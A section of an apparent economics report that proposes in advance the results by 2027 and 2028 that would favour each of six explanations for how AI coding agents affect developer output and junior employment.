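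### Results that would favor each explanation

The thresholds in the table below are this report's own proposal and do not come from a published study. Setting them in advance is useful because almost any result can be made to fit a favored explanation afterward. "Finished work" means software that customers were still using six months after its release, measured for the same teams since 2025. "Heavy users" are developers who have agents write most of their code. The "youth gap" is the shortfall in employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the two most AI-exposed groups of occupations, compared with the other three groups. It was 15 percent in July 2025 and 19 percent in June 2026.

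| Explanation | Favored by the end of 2027 if | Favored by the end of 2028 if |
|---|---|---|
| Weak transfer from benchmarks | Reviewers reject over 40% of agents' changes that pass all tests, and heavy users finish less than 10% more work than in 2025 | Reviewers still reject over 30%, and the gain is below 15% |
| Bottlenecks | Reviewers reject under 20%, and heavy users merge at least 50% more code but finish less than 15% more work | Heavy users merge at least twice as much code but finish less than 25% more work |
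| Slow adoption | Heavy users finish at least 25% more work but are fewer than half of developers | Average output rises by about 2.5% for every further 10% of developers who become heavy users |
| Growing demand | Products whose prices fell 10% relative to others sold over 11% more, and early adopters of agents hired at least as many developers as late ones | The number of developers grows by at least 3% a year, and the number aged 22 to 25 also grows |
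| Non-AI causes | The youth gap is below 15%, and junior hiring at early and late adopters differs by less than 5% | The youth gap is below 10%, although the use of agents has kept growing |
| Effect hidden in hiring | The youth gap is at least 25%, and early adopters hire at least 20% fewer junior developers but lose staff at the same rate as late ones | The youth gap is at least 30%, and early adopters employ at least 5% fewer developers |

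The rejection rates are based on METR's finding that maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed SWE-bench's tests. Newer agents should do better, so a rate still above 40 percent would be a bad sign. The figure for growing demand is 11 percent because demand must rise by about that much to keep total spending unchanged after a 10 percent price cut (1/0.9 is about 1.11). The youth gap widened by about 4 points in the year to June 2026. At that pace, it would reach about 25 percent at the end of 2027 and 30 percent a year later.

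Comparisons of early and late adopters should use contract-review dates or staggered rollouts, and should treat a difference as evidence only if its confidence interval excludes zero. The household survey should count as evidence for or against an effect of agents only if growth in coders' employment changes by at least 4 percentage points a year by the end of 2027, or 2.6 points by the end of 2028. Results between two thresholds, such as a youth gap of 20 percent, would favor neither side. Wage records arrive late, so a verdict at the end of 2027 would rest partly on data from that spring.

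More than one row could turn out to be true. For example, a firm might hire fewer beginners while its senior engineers spend their days reviewing code, which would fit both bottlenecks and an effect hidden in hiring. None of the six explanations would fit a clear rise in separations at early adopters, say 20 percent more than at late ones, while the early adopters' software output kept growing. That result would suggest that agents had begun to replace developers who already had jobs.
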